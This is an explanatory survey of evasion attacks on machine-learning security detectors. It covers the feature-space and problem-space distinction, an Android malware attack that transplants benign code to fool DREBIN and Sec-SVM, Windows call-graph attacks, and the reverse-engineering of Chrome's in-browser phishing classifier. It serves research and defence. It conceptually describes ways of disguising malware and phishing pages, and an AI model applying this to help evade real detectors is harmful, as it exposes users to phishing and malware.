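# Feature space, problem space and website space in attacks on machine-learning detectors

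## How a detector processes an object and where an attacker can alter it

A machine-learning detector is a program that labels an object as malicious or benign using a model trained on earlier examples. The object may be a web page, a phone app, a document or a stream of network traffic. Feature extraction first measures the object, for example by counting the links on a page or the characters in a web address, and records the results as a list of numbers called the feature vector. The model then assigns a label based on this list, not on the object itself. Defenders use such detectors because an older tool, the blocklist of known bad addresses, only catches pages that somebody has already reported, and phishers keep changing addresses to stay off it.

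To get a malicious object past a detector, an attacker can change the object or try to change the numbers the detector computes from it. Researchers call the first a problem-space change and the second a feature-space change. Attackers can alter any object they make, but the numbers exist only inside someone else's detector. Laboratory studies have often altered the numbers directly, which is easy for a researcher who owns the detector. People have long disagreed about whether the results of these studies carry over to real attackers.

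### From page to verdict

Take a phishing page, a web page that imitates, for example, a bank's login form in order to collect passwords. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, describe its way through a detector with a few symbols. The page together with its address is x. Feature extraction turns x into a feature vector F(x), where F is the set of features that the developer has chosen. The model M takes the vector and returns a label y, either "phishing" or "benign":

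x → F(x) → M(F(x)) = y

The developer trained M on pages with known labels. The scheme assumes that x is not on a blocklist, since a blocklist match would determine the result without M.

F, the example detector's feature set, has 57 members. Thirty-five concern the address and the records behind it, such as the age of the domain, and 22 concern the page's HTML, such as the ratio of internal to external objects. The first feature is URL length, the number of characters in the address. Phishing addresses tend to be long, so a long address counts as evidence of phishing, which the model weighs together with the other features.

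*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) generalizes this scheme to any domain. A feature mapping φ takes an object z from the problem space Z and returns a vector x of n numbers, so that φ(z) = x. (Here x is the vector, while in the phishing notation x is the page.) The definition also covers mappings that nobody designed by hand, such as the internal features a neural network computes from raw input.

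Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious objects that it flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign objects that it flags. A detector that flags 970 out of 1,000 phishing pages has a detection rate of 97 per cent. If it also flags 10 out of 1,000 benign pages, its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. Most pages are benign, so even this rate produces many false alarms, 10,000 for every million benign pages. A defender therefore cannot respond to every evasion by flagging more pages.

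An evasion attack is a change ε, the perturbation, that makes the model label a malicious object benign. The object must remain malicious and keep working. A phisher who replaces a look-alike address with the genuine company's address has not carried out an evasion attack, because the address no longer leads to the phishing page. Evasion happens when the model is in use, after training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use this timing to distinguish evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training. A successful evasion attack lowers the detection rate but leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged, because the attacker alters only malicious objects.

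### The names of the spaces

Problem space is the general term for the set of real objects before the detector processes them. Apruzzese and colleagues call it the website space when the objects are web pages. Usage is fairly consistent across the field. *PhishLang* (2024), a paper on a phishing detector that runs on the user's machine, contrasts the feature space with direct changes to the page in the problem space. In network security, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes the same distinction between the network flow and the feature vector.

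*SpacePhish* divides the feature space into two parts. In the preprocessing space, the detector computes the features. It then checks the vector for corrupt or impossible values. The machine-learning space comes after this check, immediately before the model. With the website space, there are three places where an attacker can introduce the perturbation ε. The framework is still used to build test pages. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026), which presents a newer phishing detector, describes it as one of the most established frameworks for this purpose.

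Each space is named for where the attacker makes a change, not where that change takes effect. The two are easy to confuse because every perturbation has to reach the feature vector to influence the model. Apruzzese and colleagues test one attack that alters the links on a page so that the extractor fails to count them. The effect arises during preprocessing, but the attack belongs to the website space because the attacker has changed only the page.

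An attacker with access to the output space, where the verdict leaves the model, could also overwrite "phishing" with "benign". Apruzzese and colleagues do not count this as an attack on the model, because the change has no relationship to M. The model received the right numbers and gave the right answer, so better training would not have helped. The same change would defeat a detector that uses no machine learning.

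### Changing the URL length in three places

Suppose a phishing page has a 40-character address, and the attacker believes the model would be less likely to flag the page if the address were shorter.

**Website space.** The attacker shortens the real address. This takes no access to the detector, since phishers choose their own addresses. The constraints are physical ones. An address cannot be one character long, it must still lead to the page, and the page must still deceive its visitors. Apruzzese and colleagues show the step on a real phishing page from 2022, whose address of 52 characters shrinks to 22 with a link-shortening service. (They give the shorter figure as 14, which leaves out the "https" prefix that the 52 includes.)

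Shortening the address may not change what the model receives. The feature set may not include the address's length, and some developers deliberately leave out features that an attacker can easily alter. The example detector also computes features by thresholds, so the length feature stays the same if the shorter address falls on the same side of the threshold as the old one. A detector that follows the short link to its destination can still measure the original address. Shortening also alters many features at once, and the list of 57 features includes "URL_short", which presumably marks the use of a shortening service. If so, the attacker has replaced one suspicious sign with another.

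**Preprocessing space.** The address keeps its 40 characters, but the detector records 20. The attacker needs write access to feature extraction, for instance by compromising a computer where the detector runs as part of the browser. Apruzzese and colleagues imagine a planted rule that makes the extractor report a particular address as short. The false value goes straight into the feature vector, so it is certain to reach the detector.

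The altered vector must still pass the validity check, so it must describe a page that could exist and its features must be consistent with each other. The example detector appears to record both the total length of the address and the length of its longest word. A vector with a total length of 20 and a longest word of 28 would be inconsistent, so the attacker would have to falsify both numbers.

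In **machine-learning space**, the attacker writes the value 0 into the feature vector just before it reaches the model. No real address has a length of 0, and the validity check would have rejected the value, but that check has already run. This attack requires write access to a deeper part of the detector than feature extraction. The altered values need not be physically possible or consistent with other features, because the model processes whatever numbers it receives and cannot check their origin. The change is certain to reach the model, and Apruzzese and colleagues expect such impossible values to make the model respond strangely.

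Even so, *SpacePhish* does not claim that any of the three guarantees evasion. M uses the whole feature vector, and a page with a short address may still have a suspiciously young domain and links typical of a phishing page. In a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that compare features with thresholds, an impossible address length of 0 takes the same branches as any other length below the lowest threshold, so it gains the attacker nothing over a very short address that could exist. The attackers in *SpacePhish* also never see the model's output, even when they change its input directly, so they have to guess which perturbations will work.

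All three routes can produce the same vector. The model receives the same recorded length of 20 whether the attacker obtained a 20-character address, tampered with the extractor or overwrote the value later. Only the recorded value of 0 requires the attacker to act in the machine-learning space. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a perturbation is not unrealistic merely because a researcher introduced it in the feature space. They make this point against Pierazzi and colleagues, who stress the inverse feature-mapping problem, which is the difficulty of finding a real object that has a given feature vector. An attacker who can write the vector directly does not need to find such an object.

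### What access costs

Apruzzese and colleagues rank the attacker's costs as follows:

website space ≪ preprocessing space < machine-learning space

Attacks that require compromising the detector are much harder than those that need no access to it. By one estimate, the easiest website attacks take a dozen lines of elementary code and a rough idea of how phishing detectors work, which a phisher can get from published research. An attack in the preprocessing space requires a break-in, which is difficult but more feasible where the extractor's code is public. An attack in the machine-learning space is harder still, because that space lies deeper in the detector and the model is likely to be specific to one environment.

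This ranking is a judgement about what each attacker has to do, not a measurement, and the paper that proposes it calls for measures of the human effort behind an attack. The gap between attacks from outside the detector and attacks inside it is hard to dispute, but the order of the two inner spaces is less certain. An attacker who can rewrite the extractor on a victim's laptop can probably also reach the model's input on that machine, and in a detector without a validity check the two spaces allow exactly the same perturbations.

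In an extended version of the work, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) point out that an attacker with write access to an inner space can also use the outer ones. An attacker who can set a value to 0 just before it reaches the model can also produce the perturbations of the preprocessing space, and can always edit the page.

It is less clear why an attacker with that much access would bother to alter features. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, exclude direct modification of the detector from their model of a realistic attacker. They argue that a rational attacker who controls the detector has more direct and reliable ways to reach any goal. Overwriting the verdict would be an obvious example. *SpacePhish*, which has the same first author, treats a feature-space attack as possible and gives the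 example of a compromised device with a detector on board, but grants that the barrier is high. The project's website, *SpacePhish Description and Resources* (2022), repeats that the attacker must compromise the detector in some way. Both papers therefore make a real feature-space attack depend on compromising the detector, but they disagree about whether the case is worth modelling. The 2021 paper's objection seems strong wherever the intruder can reach the verdict as easily as the features.

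### What the attacker knows and where the attacker can write

Most discussions of attacks on machine learning sort attackers by what they know. In the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge, but may be able to submit objects and see the model's outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between and may, for instance, know the feature representation but not the model.

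These labels do not specify what the attacker can change. A white-box attacker may have read all of the detector's code but be unable to alter it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list capabilities separately, including control over the objects the model receives during use, control over the source code, control over the model's parameters, and query access. They add that access can be crucial even if the attacker cannot modify anything, because it provides the knowledge for stronger attacks.

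The 2021 paper on network detectors by Apruzzese and colleagues divides an attacker's abilities more finely, into five "powers": access to the training data, knowledge of the feature set, knowledge of the trained model, the ability to observe the detector's outputs, and the depth at which the attacker can manipulate data. It therefore separates knowing which features a detector uses from being able to write their values. It also splits access to training data into reading and writing, and notes that an attacker could insert new training samples without learning which features the detector computes from them.

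The standard phisher in *SpacePhish* is a grey-box attacker who can alter only the website space. This phisher knows some subset K of the feature set F, knows nothing about the model or its training data, and cannot query the detector. K may be empty, in which case the phisher has guessed wrong about every feature and the perturbation will probably have little effect. Apruzzese and colleagues rate an attacker who has found out the extractor's exact thresholds as needing far more resources than one who guesses, although both edit only their own page.

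The table crosses the two dimensions, again with URL length as the feature.

| Where the attacker can write | Attacker knows little about the detector | Attacker knows the whole detector |
|---|---|---|
| Website space | Shortens the real address on a guess that length matters | Shortens the real address just enough to cross the extractor's threshold |
| Preprocessing space | Makes the extractor record 20 instead of 40, without knowing how the model weighs length | Works out beforehand which valid recorded length, if any, would change the label |
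| Machine-learning space | Writes 0 and hopes for a benign label | Searches for any set of values, possible or not, that the model labels benign |

Some combinations in the table are harder to find in practice than others. Someone who can rewrite an extractor can usually read it too, so an attacker who can act in the machine-learning space but knows almost nothing about the detector is mostly useful for experiments. Apruzzese and colleagues use this attacker to compare the spaces while holding knowledge roughly constant. The opposite combination, full knowledge but access only to the website, is easier to find outside the laboratory. If a developer publishes a detector's code and trained model, any phisher can study both in full but can still change only the phishing page.

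## Android malware and the step from feature vector to working app

An Android malware writer is in the same position as that phisher. A feature vector that the model would label benign is useless until someone builds an app that has it. Pierazzi and colleagues worked out what building such an app requires, first as a general theory and then by automatically building thousands of them.

### The same attack in two spaces

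The detectors in their theory compute a score f(x) from the feature vector x. A positive score means malicious and a negative score means benign. In the feature space, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that lowers the score the most:

minimise f(x + δ), where δ satisfies Ω

Ω is the set of feature constraints, which limit how the feature values may change. Suppose each feature is 1 if the app contains a certain item and 0 if it does not. If the attacker only adds code, Ω allows a 0 to become a 1 but not the reverse. An attacker who knows f can usually tackle this problem with standard optimisation. The gradient of f shows how a small change in each feature affects the score, and the attacker moves the vector in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

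In the problem space, the attacker starts from the app z itself:

minimise f(φ(T(z))), where T(z) satisfies Γ

T is a sequence of transformations that each turn one real object into another, and Γ is the set of constraints on the result. The attacker searches over changes to the app and can influence the feature values only through the feature mapping φ.

Building an app that matches the solution to the first problem would mean running φ backwards, which is the inverse feature-mapping problem. This is hard because feature extraction discards most of what an app contains, so many different apps share a vector, while other vectors belong to no working app. Image classifiers are easier to attack in this respect because the mapping from pixels to features is differentiable, whereas the mapping from an app to a list of zeros and ones has no gradient. An attacker can follow the gradient back to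 the pixels, even though nobody can recover the exact picture from the features.

Pierazzi and colleagues describe two ways around this. An attacker can mutate the object more or less at random and learn from the changes in score which mutations help. Or the attacker can build an approximate inverse, such as a catalogue of possible changes with their known effects on the features, and use the gradient to choose among them. Pierazzi and colleagues use a catalogue in their own Android attack.

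### The four constraints

The first of Γ's four parts is the set of available transformations, the changes the attacker can make. An attacker can set a pixel in an image to any whole number from 0 to 255, but has fewer options with a compiled program because removing or rewriting code can easily break it. Pierazzi and colleagues allow only additions in their Android attack, so that the malicious code stays intact.

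The altered object must also do what the original did, a constraint called preserved semantics. In the formal definition, the attacker picks a collection of automated tests, and the object must give the same result on each one before and after the change. For example, an earlier group altered malicious PDF files, then opened them in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to check that the malicious network activity still occurred.

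Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This is hard to automate, so the definition relies on manual tests. For example, researchers who disguised the authorship of source code asked software developers whether the result looked human-written.

The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing. A defender may clean an object before measuring it, for example by compressing an image, filtering noise out of a recording or stripping unreachable code from a program. The altered object T(z) must come through such a cleaning step A unchanged, so that A(T(z)) = T(z). This cleaning happens before feature extraction, so it is not the preprocessing space of *SpacePhish*. One attack on PDF detectors worked partly because the detectors had learned to treat font objects as a sign of a benign file. A defender can easily remove that kind of clue, so an attack that depends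 on it may stop working.

Pierazzi and colleagues use the four constraints to criticize earlier attacks. They say that one Android attack broke most of the apps it altered, and that another declared permissions the app never used, which a simple check could find without machine learning. Both attacks could produce a vector that the model labelled benign, but a real attacker would have had trouble using the apps.

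The constraints on the app, Γ, determine the constraints on the feature vector, Ω. Γ can also contain rules that Ω cannot express. For example, an attacker may want to keep the app's size close to that of ordinary apps, but no rule about the feature vector can enforce this if the detector does not measure size.

### Side-effect features

Suppose the attacker wants to turn on a feature that records whether an app calls a particular system function. The call needs valid parameters, and the app has to import whatever the call depends on. Merging the new code with the old may also force the attacker to rename duplicate items. Each of these steps can change further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write them as η, so the working app has the vector

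φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The attacker chose δ to lower the score, but η comes from the need to keep the app valid, so it can raise or lower the score. η also depends on the app that receives the code. If the new code needs a permission that the app already requests, that permission is not a side effect.

A linear classifier scores an app by adding up the weights of the features present in it, plus a constant. In an invented example, the constant is −1.0 and the malware has two features, sending text messages (weight +1.1) and contacting a fixed address (+0.7). Its score is 0.8, so the detector labels it malicious.

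The attacker considers adding a map screen, which is common in benign apps and has a weight of −1.0. Working map code also needs the location permission (+0.5) and a map library (−0.1). The attacker also considers a settings screen (−0.6), which needs a layout library (−0.4) and the storage permission (+0.1).

| Invented case | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 0.8 | Malicious |
| Vector with only the map feature switched on | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 | Benign |
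| Working app with the map screen | 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2 | Malicious |
| Vector with only the settings feature switched on | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | Malicious |
| Working app with the settings screen | 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1 | Benign |

An attacker needs to know the net effect of each piece of code, including its side effects. The map screen looks better in the feature space, but its net effect is only −0.6 and it fails in practice. The settings screen looks too weak in the feature space but works, because its side effects bring the net effect to −0.9.

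Pierazzi and colleagues compare eleven attacks on images, audio, text, documents and programs, including their own. They list substantial side effects for only three, one on JavaScript and two on Android apps. All three transplant code from one program into another. They list no such effects for changing pixels or adding bytes to the end of a Windows program.

### When a feature-space result carries over

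Two theorems connect the spaces. According to the first, a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under Ω. If an altered app satisfies Γ and evades the detector, subtracting the original app's feature vector from the altered app's gives a perturbation that brings the score below zero. Since Ω allows everything that Γ allows, this perturbation also solves the feature-space problem. In the example, the working app with the settings screen corresponds to a perturbation that switches on three features at once.

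So if no permitted perturbation of the vector evades the detector, no app will either. An attacker also cannot reach a lower score with a real app than the best score in the feature space, because real apps give the attacker fewer options.

A feature-space attack is not enough by itself to produce a working object, as the map screen shows. By the second theorem, it is enough if, for every perturbation that Ω permits, the attacker knows a valid transformation that produces exactly that perturbation, without side effects. The attacker can then turn any successful vector into a working object. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. If the condition holds only for some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those.

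The condition is much stronger than an attacker needs. One evasive vector that corresponds to a working app is enough, even if most other vectors correspond to no app. If a detector's features are hard to control separately, the second theorem no longer guarantees the attacker success, but an attack may still succeed.

For testing a detector in the feature space, the first theorem is more useful, but it depends on getting Ω right. If Ω is too loose, the test includes vectors that no app can have. The tester may then find attacks that nobody could carry out, but a negative result is still sound. If Ω is too strict, it excludes vectors that real apps have, and a negative result means little. A tester can make both mistakes at once. In the invented example, a rule that only one feature may change would allow the map vector, which no working app has, and exclude the settings app, which an attacker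 could build.

Studies of these attacks often limit how many features an attacker may change. One earlier Android study allowed at most 20. Pierazzi and colleagues report that evading the hardened detector in their experiment takes more than 50 changed features on average. A tester who applied the limit of 20 there would wrongly conclude that many malicious apps could not be disguised.

The search must also be thorough, because failing to find a perturbation does not prove that none exists. If a linear classifier uses binary features and the attacker can only add features, the lowest possible score is easy to find by adding every available feature with a negative weight. For neural networks, a gradient-based search may not find the lowest score.

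### Building the apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested the theory in 2019 on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They labelled the apps with VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus programs. They counted an app as malicious if at least four programs flagged it and as benign if none did, and discarded the rest.

The first target was DREBIN, a 2014 detector that records whether an app contains items such as particular permissions, web addresses and screens, then classifies the app with a linear model. The second was Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN hardened against evasion. It limits the weight of any single feature, which spreads the decision over many features, so an attacker has to change more of them.

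The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. DREBIN detected 5,330 of them (about 90 per cent) and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69 per cent). Pierazzi and colleagues attributed Sec-SVM's lower rate partly to the defence and partly to their training procedure. For each detector, they tested their attack only on the apps it had caught, because the rest already evaded it.

The attack copies pieces of working code from benign apps into the malware. Each piece carries a feature that the classifier treats as benign, together with the code it needs to be valid. To estimate the side effects in advance, the researchers inserted each piece into a nearly empty app and extracted its features. They discarded pieces that made an app look more malicious overall and kept the rest as a catalogue. For each malicious app, the program picked the most useful pieces from the catalogue until the combined score was low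 enough.

The added code never runs, so the malware behaves as before. The researchers also designed the additions to survive program analysis that removes unreachable code. For plausibility, they relied on using code from real apps and limiting the number of new permissions. As a basic check, they installed and started the altered apps on a phone emulator.

They ran each attack in a low-confidence version, which stops as soon as the score is below zero, and a high-confidence version, which continues until the score is well inside the range of ordinary benign apps.

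| Attack | Apps built without tool errors | Share of those apps that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, low confidence | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN, high confidence | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, low confidence | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 73.3% | 100% |

The perfect success rate applies only to the apps in the middle column. The code-analysis tool crashed on or could not write the rest, which made up between a tenth and a quarter of the total. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs in a research prototype and exclude them from the success rate. But an attacker using the same tool would have hit the same bugs. With the failures included, the researchers turned between 73 and 90 per cent of the caught malware into evasive apps.

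Choosing the pieces of code took almost no time, and inserting them took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. Once the catalogue exists, disguising another app therefore takes little time, and Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that criminals could offer the process as a service.

Malware authors can already hide their code with ordinary obfuscation, which scrambles a program to make it hard to read. But antivirus companies often treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware, whereas the transplanted code looks like part of a normal app. An attacker could use both.

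### Why counting features misled

The original evaluation of Sec-SVM measured an attacker's effort by the size of the change to the feature vector, and the hardening worked by that measure. In the 2019 experiment, evading Sec-SVM also took more added features than evading DREBIN, but the attack still succeeded every time an app could be built.

However, an attacker's effort is not proportional to the number of features changed. One piece of transplanted code can switch on many features, as the settings screen in the invented example switched on three. Pierazzi and colleagues compared several statistics of the altered apps with those of benign apps. The apps built to evade Sec-SVM had somewhat higher values, but most stayed within the normal range, and they differed little from the apps built to evade DREBIN. Evading Sec-SVM required a much larger perturbation in the feature space than evading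 DREBIN, but only a slightly larger change in the problem space.

Sec-SVM had some effect, since the tool failed more often when it had to add more code. But a defender who looked only at the feature counts would have expected far more protection.

Pierazzi and colleagues suggest looking at classifiers in which adding a feature can never lower the malware score. That would block attacks that only add benign features. The loss of accuracy appears to be large. In another group's tests on Windows malware, such classifiers had many false alarms and their detection rate fell by 13 per cent on average. An attacker might also reverse the method and transplant a small amount of malicious code into a benign app.

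*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) adds experiments with adversarial training, in which the developer trains the detector on disguised malware. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) found that training on realizable examples improves robustness only under certain conditions.

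### How far the Android result reaches

The attacker in the experiment has perfect knowledge of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the weights. This is a reasonable way to test a defence, since a detector should not depend on keeping its design secret. It also makes the 100 per cent result less surprising, because an attacker who knows the weights of a linear score can estimate in advance how each piece of code will change it. The experiment also shows that benign apps supply enough usable pieces of code, even after counting their side effects. It does not measure how well the attack would work if the attacker had to guess the weights.

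Pierazzi and colleagues also split the apps into training and test sets at random, so the detector trained on apps from the same period as those it later classified. In real use, a detector trained on last year's apps has to classify this year's. They chose a random split so that they could attribute evasion to their modifications rather than to changes in malware over time. They argue that this makes evasion harder for the attacker, because the detector is likely to be more confident about familiar kinds of app. That seems right for a single attack, but a random split can't show how evasion interacts with the detector's ageing. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), most evaluations still don't address this interaction, because they assume that the mix of apps stays fixed.

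*DroidBreaker*, a paper on a newer Android attack, calls existing problem-space attacks "largely impractical". It argues that transplanting whole benign modules brings in many side-effect features and often makes the app impossible to build. The failure rates above support part of this. But at least 73 per cent of the apps in the 2019 attack did build, and all of those evaded the detector, so "largely impractical" seems too strong for that attack unless many of the finished apps fail in use. The 2019 researchers could not rule that out, because they confirmed that the apps started on an emulator but could not test every path through them. They relied on the design of the attack for the untested paths.

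### Windows programs and Windows feature vectors in 2026

Research on Windows malware in 2026 still includes both kinds of test. *PhantomCall* (2026) presents an attack on real programs in which the attacker knows nothing about the detector's internals and can only submit a program and receive a label and a score.

The attack changes a program's function call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Several recent detectors use this graph because it reflects how a program is organised. The attack enlarges the graph by adding functions that should not change the program's behaviour. Unlike the code in the Android experiment, these functions run.

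This attacker does not need to solve the inverse feature-mapping problem. The attacker changes the program, submits it, and uses the score to decide whether to keep the change. Since the detector scores the finished program, each score already includes the change's side effects. The attack depends on queries, though, and a detector that returned only a label would give the search much less information.

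The researchers used malware collected in 2025 to test the attack on three detectors from the research literature. One reads a program's raw bytes, another combines the call graph with the control flow inside each function, and the third uses only the call graph. They set each detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and then 1 per cent. The best version of the attack succeeded in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the detector and the false-alarm rate. Results were almost the same for malware that the detectors had flagged with at least 95 per cent confidence.

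In sandbox tests, 86 to 97 per cent of the evaluated evasive variants kept their original behaviour. If those variants are typical, at least about 73 per cent of attempts in every setting produced working malware that evaded the detector (an 85 per cent evasion rate multiplied by the 86 per cent that kept their behaviour).

The defences were only partly effective. Further training on adversarial examples reduced the attack's success to between 26 and 83 per cent, depending on the detector. Simple rules based on the unusual structure of the altered programs caught all of them without machine learning. But the rules also flagged 9.5 to 17.4 per cent of benign programs, which is far too many for everyday use, and a small change to the attack weakened the rule with the fewest false alarms. The attack applies only to detectors that build the call graph from direct calls within the program, and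 would need changes to work against detectors that use calls to outside libraries.

Other researchers change feature vectors without modifying any programs. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) study whether an attacker can evade a detector without alerting a drift monitor, a tool that warns the defender when the detector's outputs start to look different from before. They use BODMAS, a dataset of about 134,000 Windows programs, each described by 2,381 numbers. Their attacker knows the model and its gradients, and may change each number by a limited amount.

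Penalizing the attack for moving too far from the original malware had mixed effects on drift. In one comparison, a penalty on the overall distance between the old and new vectors reduced a standard measure of drift from 0.021 to 0.012, where 0 means no difference. A penalty based on comparing whole batches of vectors raised it to 0.11, and one of the monitoring tests detected the change. Larger perturbations evaded the classifier more often but produced more drift.

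Acharya and Zhang describe these results as measures of the classifier's and the monitor's sensitivity. They do not show that anyone can build malware with the altered vectors. The threat model assumes an attacker who can manipulate the features as the detector observes them. The result would apply directly to an intruder with write access to the feature vector, but a malware author outside the detector would still have to find a program whose features match the altered vector.

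Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attack a random forest using a smaller set of 30 features from another Windows dataset. They train a neural network to imitate the forest's labels, compute perturbations against that network and use them against the forest. FGSM, the simpler of their two methods, moves every feature by the same amount in a single step, while PGD takes ten smaller steps.

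The single-step method did better, with a peak success rate of 52.9 per cent against 45.2 per cent. But Alevcan and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, including benign programs labelled malicious and programs that the forest misclassified before any attack. The detection rate is easier to interpret, and it fell from 89 per cent to 47.5 per cent at the peak of the single-step attack.

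| Work | What the attacker changes | Access to the detector | Evidence that altered programs work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Android apps | Full knowledge | Apps install and start on an emulator |
| *PhantomCall* | Windows programs | Queries that return a label and a score | 86–97% of evaluated variants keep their behaviour |
| Acharya and Zhang | Feature vectors | Full knowledge of the model | None, since they build no programs |
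| Alevcan and colleagues | Feature vectors | Labels, used to train an imitation | None, since they build no programs |

Some of the vectors in the last study cannot belong to any program, because the attack can shift yes-or-no features, such as whether a program has a digital signature, to values that mean neither yes nor no. Alevcan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not turn the vectors back into valid programs, and describe the result as an upper-bound estimate.

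By the first theorem, a feature-space test gives an upper bound only if its constraints exclude no feasible change and its search misses no successful one. Neither condition seems to hold here. The largest permitted change is 0.2 standard deviations per feature, while an attacker who adds enough material to a program can increase its file size by much more. The search also misses solutions. When the limit rises from 0.15 to 0.20, the success rate of the single-step attack falls from 52.9 to 52.7 per cent, although the true maximum cannot fall, because every previously allowed perturbation is still allowed. The 52.9 per cent is therefore the result of one search within one limit, and attackers who build real programs could do worse or better.

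## Google's in-browser phishing filter and the difference between reading and changing a detector

In the 2019 Android experiment, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew every weight in the detector. When a detector runs on users' devices, attackers can get much of that knowledge because the developer has to give every user a copy. Google's Chrome browser has contained such a detector for years. Chrome first checks each address against a blocklist, and if it finds no match, a classifier inside the browser scores the page.

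Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, reverse-engineered this classifier and used what they learned to disguise phishing pages. Chrome had more than a billion users at the time, so they were attacking a widely used product rather than a detector built for research.

### How the 2016 filter scored a page

The filter used features of the address, the page's structure (such as whether it has a password field) and the words in its text. Each feature had a value between 0 and 1, and a yes-or-no feature was 1 if present and 0 if absent. The features fed 2,130 rules, each with a weight w. The first rule had no features, so its weight was a constant. Every other rule had between one and four features:

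L = w₁ + the sum, over all other rules, of (weight × product of the rule's feature values)

score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

Each rule multiplies its feature values together, so it has no effect if any of its features is absent. One rule had two features and a weight of −1.27, so it made a page look more legitimate only if the page had both features. Another had a single feature and a weight of +2.52.

Chrome treated a page as legitimate if its score was below the threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to L = 0. Otherwise, it sent the page's address to Google's Safe Browsing servers, which could examine the page more thoroughly, and showed a warning only if the servers confirmed the suspicion. Lowering the local score below the threshold therefore also avoided this second check.

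### What the researchers recovered

Liang and colleagues studied Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. They traced how it scored a page and read the weights from the computer's memory. Google had stored the features only as hashes, codes that are easy to compute from text but practically impossible to reverse. But anyone can hash a guess and check whether the codes match. Many of the features were ordinary words or domain names, so many guesses were right.

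The researchers identified 815 of the 1,009 features. This revealed 1,807 rules (84.8 per cent) completely and another 196 in part, leaving only 127 entirely hidden. Of the 100 rules that lowered the score most, they recovered 77 completely and 21 in part.

The guessing took about 25 hours of computing. Apruzzese and colleagues describe this as more than 24 hours of constant queries, but the researchers compared hashes on their own computers and did not query Google's servers. A defender can notice or limit queries to a server, but cannot see an attacker's offline calculations. The 25 hours also exclude the work of tracing Chromium's code, which probably took more skill than the guessing. An attacker would not need all 25 hours, though. Using text collections in seven languages, the researchers recovered 292 word features in 8.8 hours, and they considered those features sufficient for evasion.

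The researchers tested two attacks on the filter, using the 100 latest phishing pages from PhishTank, a public site that tracks phishing addresses. One attack added features that lowered a page's score, and the other removed features that raised it. Each attack got all 100 pages past the filter in what was then the latest version of Chrome. When the first attack added only structural features, it needed 2.2 per page on average and never more than six. The second never had to remove more than five features from a page.

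One page imitating Chase Bank's login page scored 0.9986. Adding six terms to its text reduced the score to 0.2784. The original score, though close to 1, corresponds to an L of only about 6.6. The six terms lowered L to about −1.0, an average drop of roughly 1.25 per term.

### Reading a detector and changing it

Liang and colleagues learned much about the feature space, but their attacks changed only the website space. They could have altered their own copy of Chromium, but that would not have affected anyone else's browser.

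The inverse feature-mapping problem was mild here, because most of the recovered features corresponded to something recognisable, such as a word or a link. Removing features was harder than adding them. One feature could belong to several rules, so deleting a suspicious word might also switch off a rule that had been lowering the score. The researchers therefore wrote a program that recalculated the score after each possible removal.

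An attacker who has compromised the victim's device can falsify the features there without changing the phishing page. But an attacker with that much control can usually record passwords as the victim types them, or take over accounts where the victim is already logged in. Such an attacker has little reason to phish, since phishing is a way to get passwords without controlling the victim's device.

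Such an intruder might still phish for a password that the victim never enters on that device. But this attack would work only on compromised devices, while a phishing page that evades the filter works against every Chrome user with the same model.

Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that ordinary phishers would bother to reverse-engineer a detector. Phishing is cheap, most attempts fail, and the developer can retrain the model and make the attacker's knowledge obsolete. This seems right for a single phisher with a single page, but someone needs to reverse-engineer the detector only once and can then share or sell the results.

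The knowledge may also have lasted longer than the argument suggests. Liang and colleagues tested their pages on version 45 of Chrome. *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined version 72 of Chromium and found 2,130 rules and 995 features to decode, the same numbers that the earlier team had needed to guess. The matching totals suggest that Google had changed the weights more readily than the features, though they do not prove that the rules were identical.

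### Keeping the page convincing

A phishing page altered to evade a detector must still fool people. Lei and colleagues criticize the 2016 attack by Liang and colleagues because it could damage a page's appearance or function, and they show an example that looks obviously wrong. Liang and colleagues had reported that their pages displayed properly and that a careful attacker could hide the additions, but they did not measure the visual difference.

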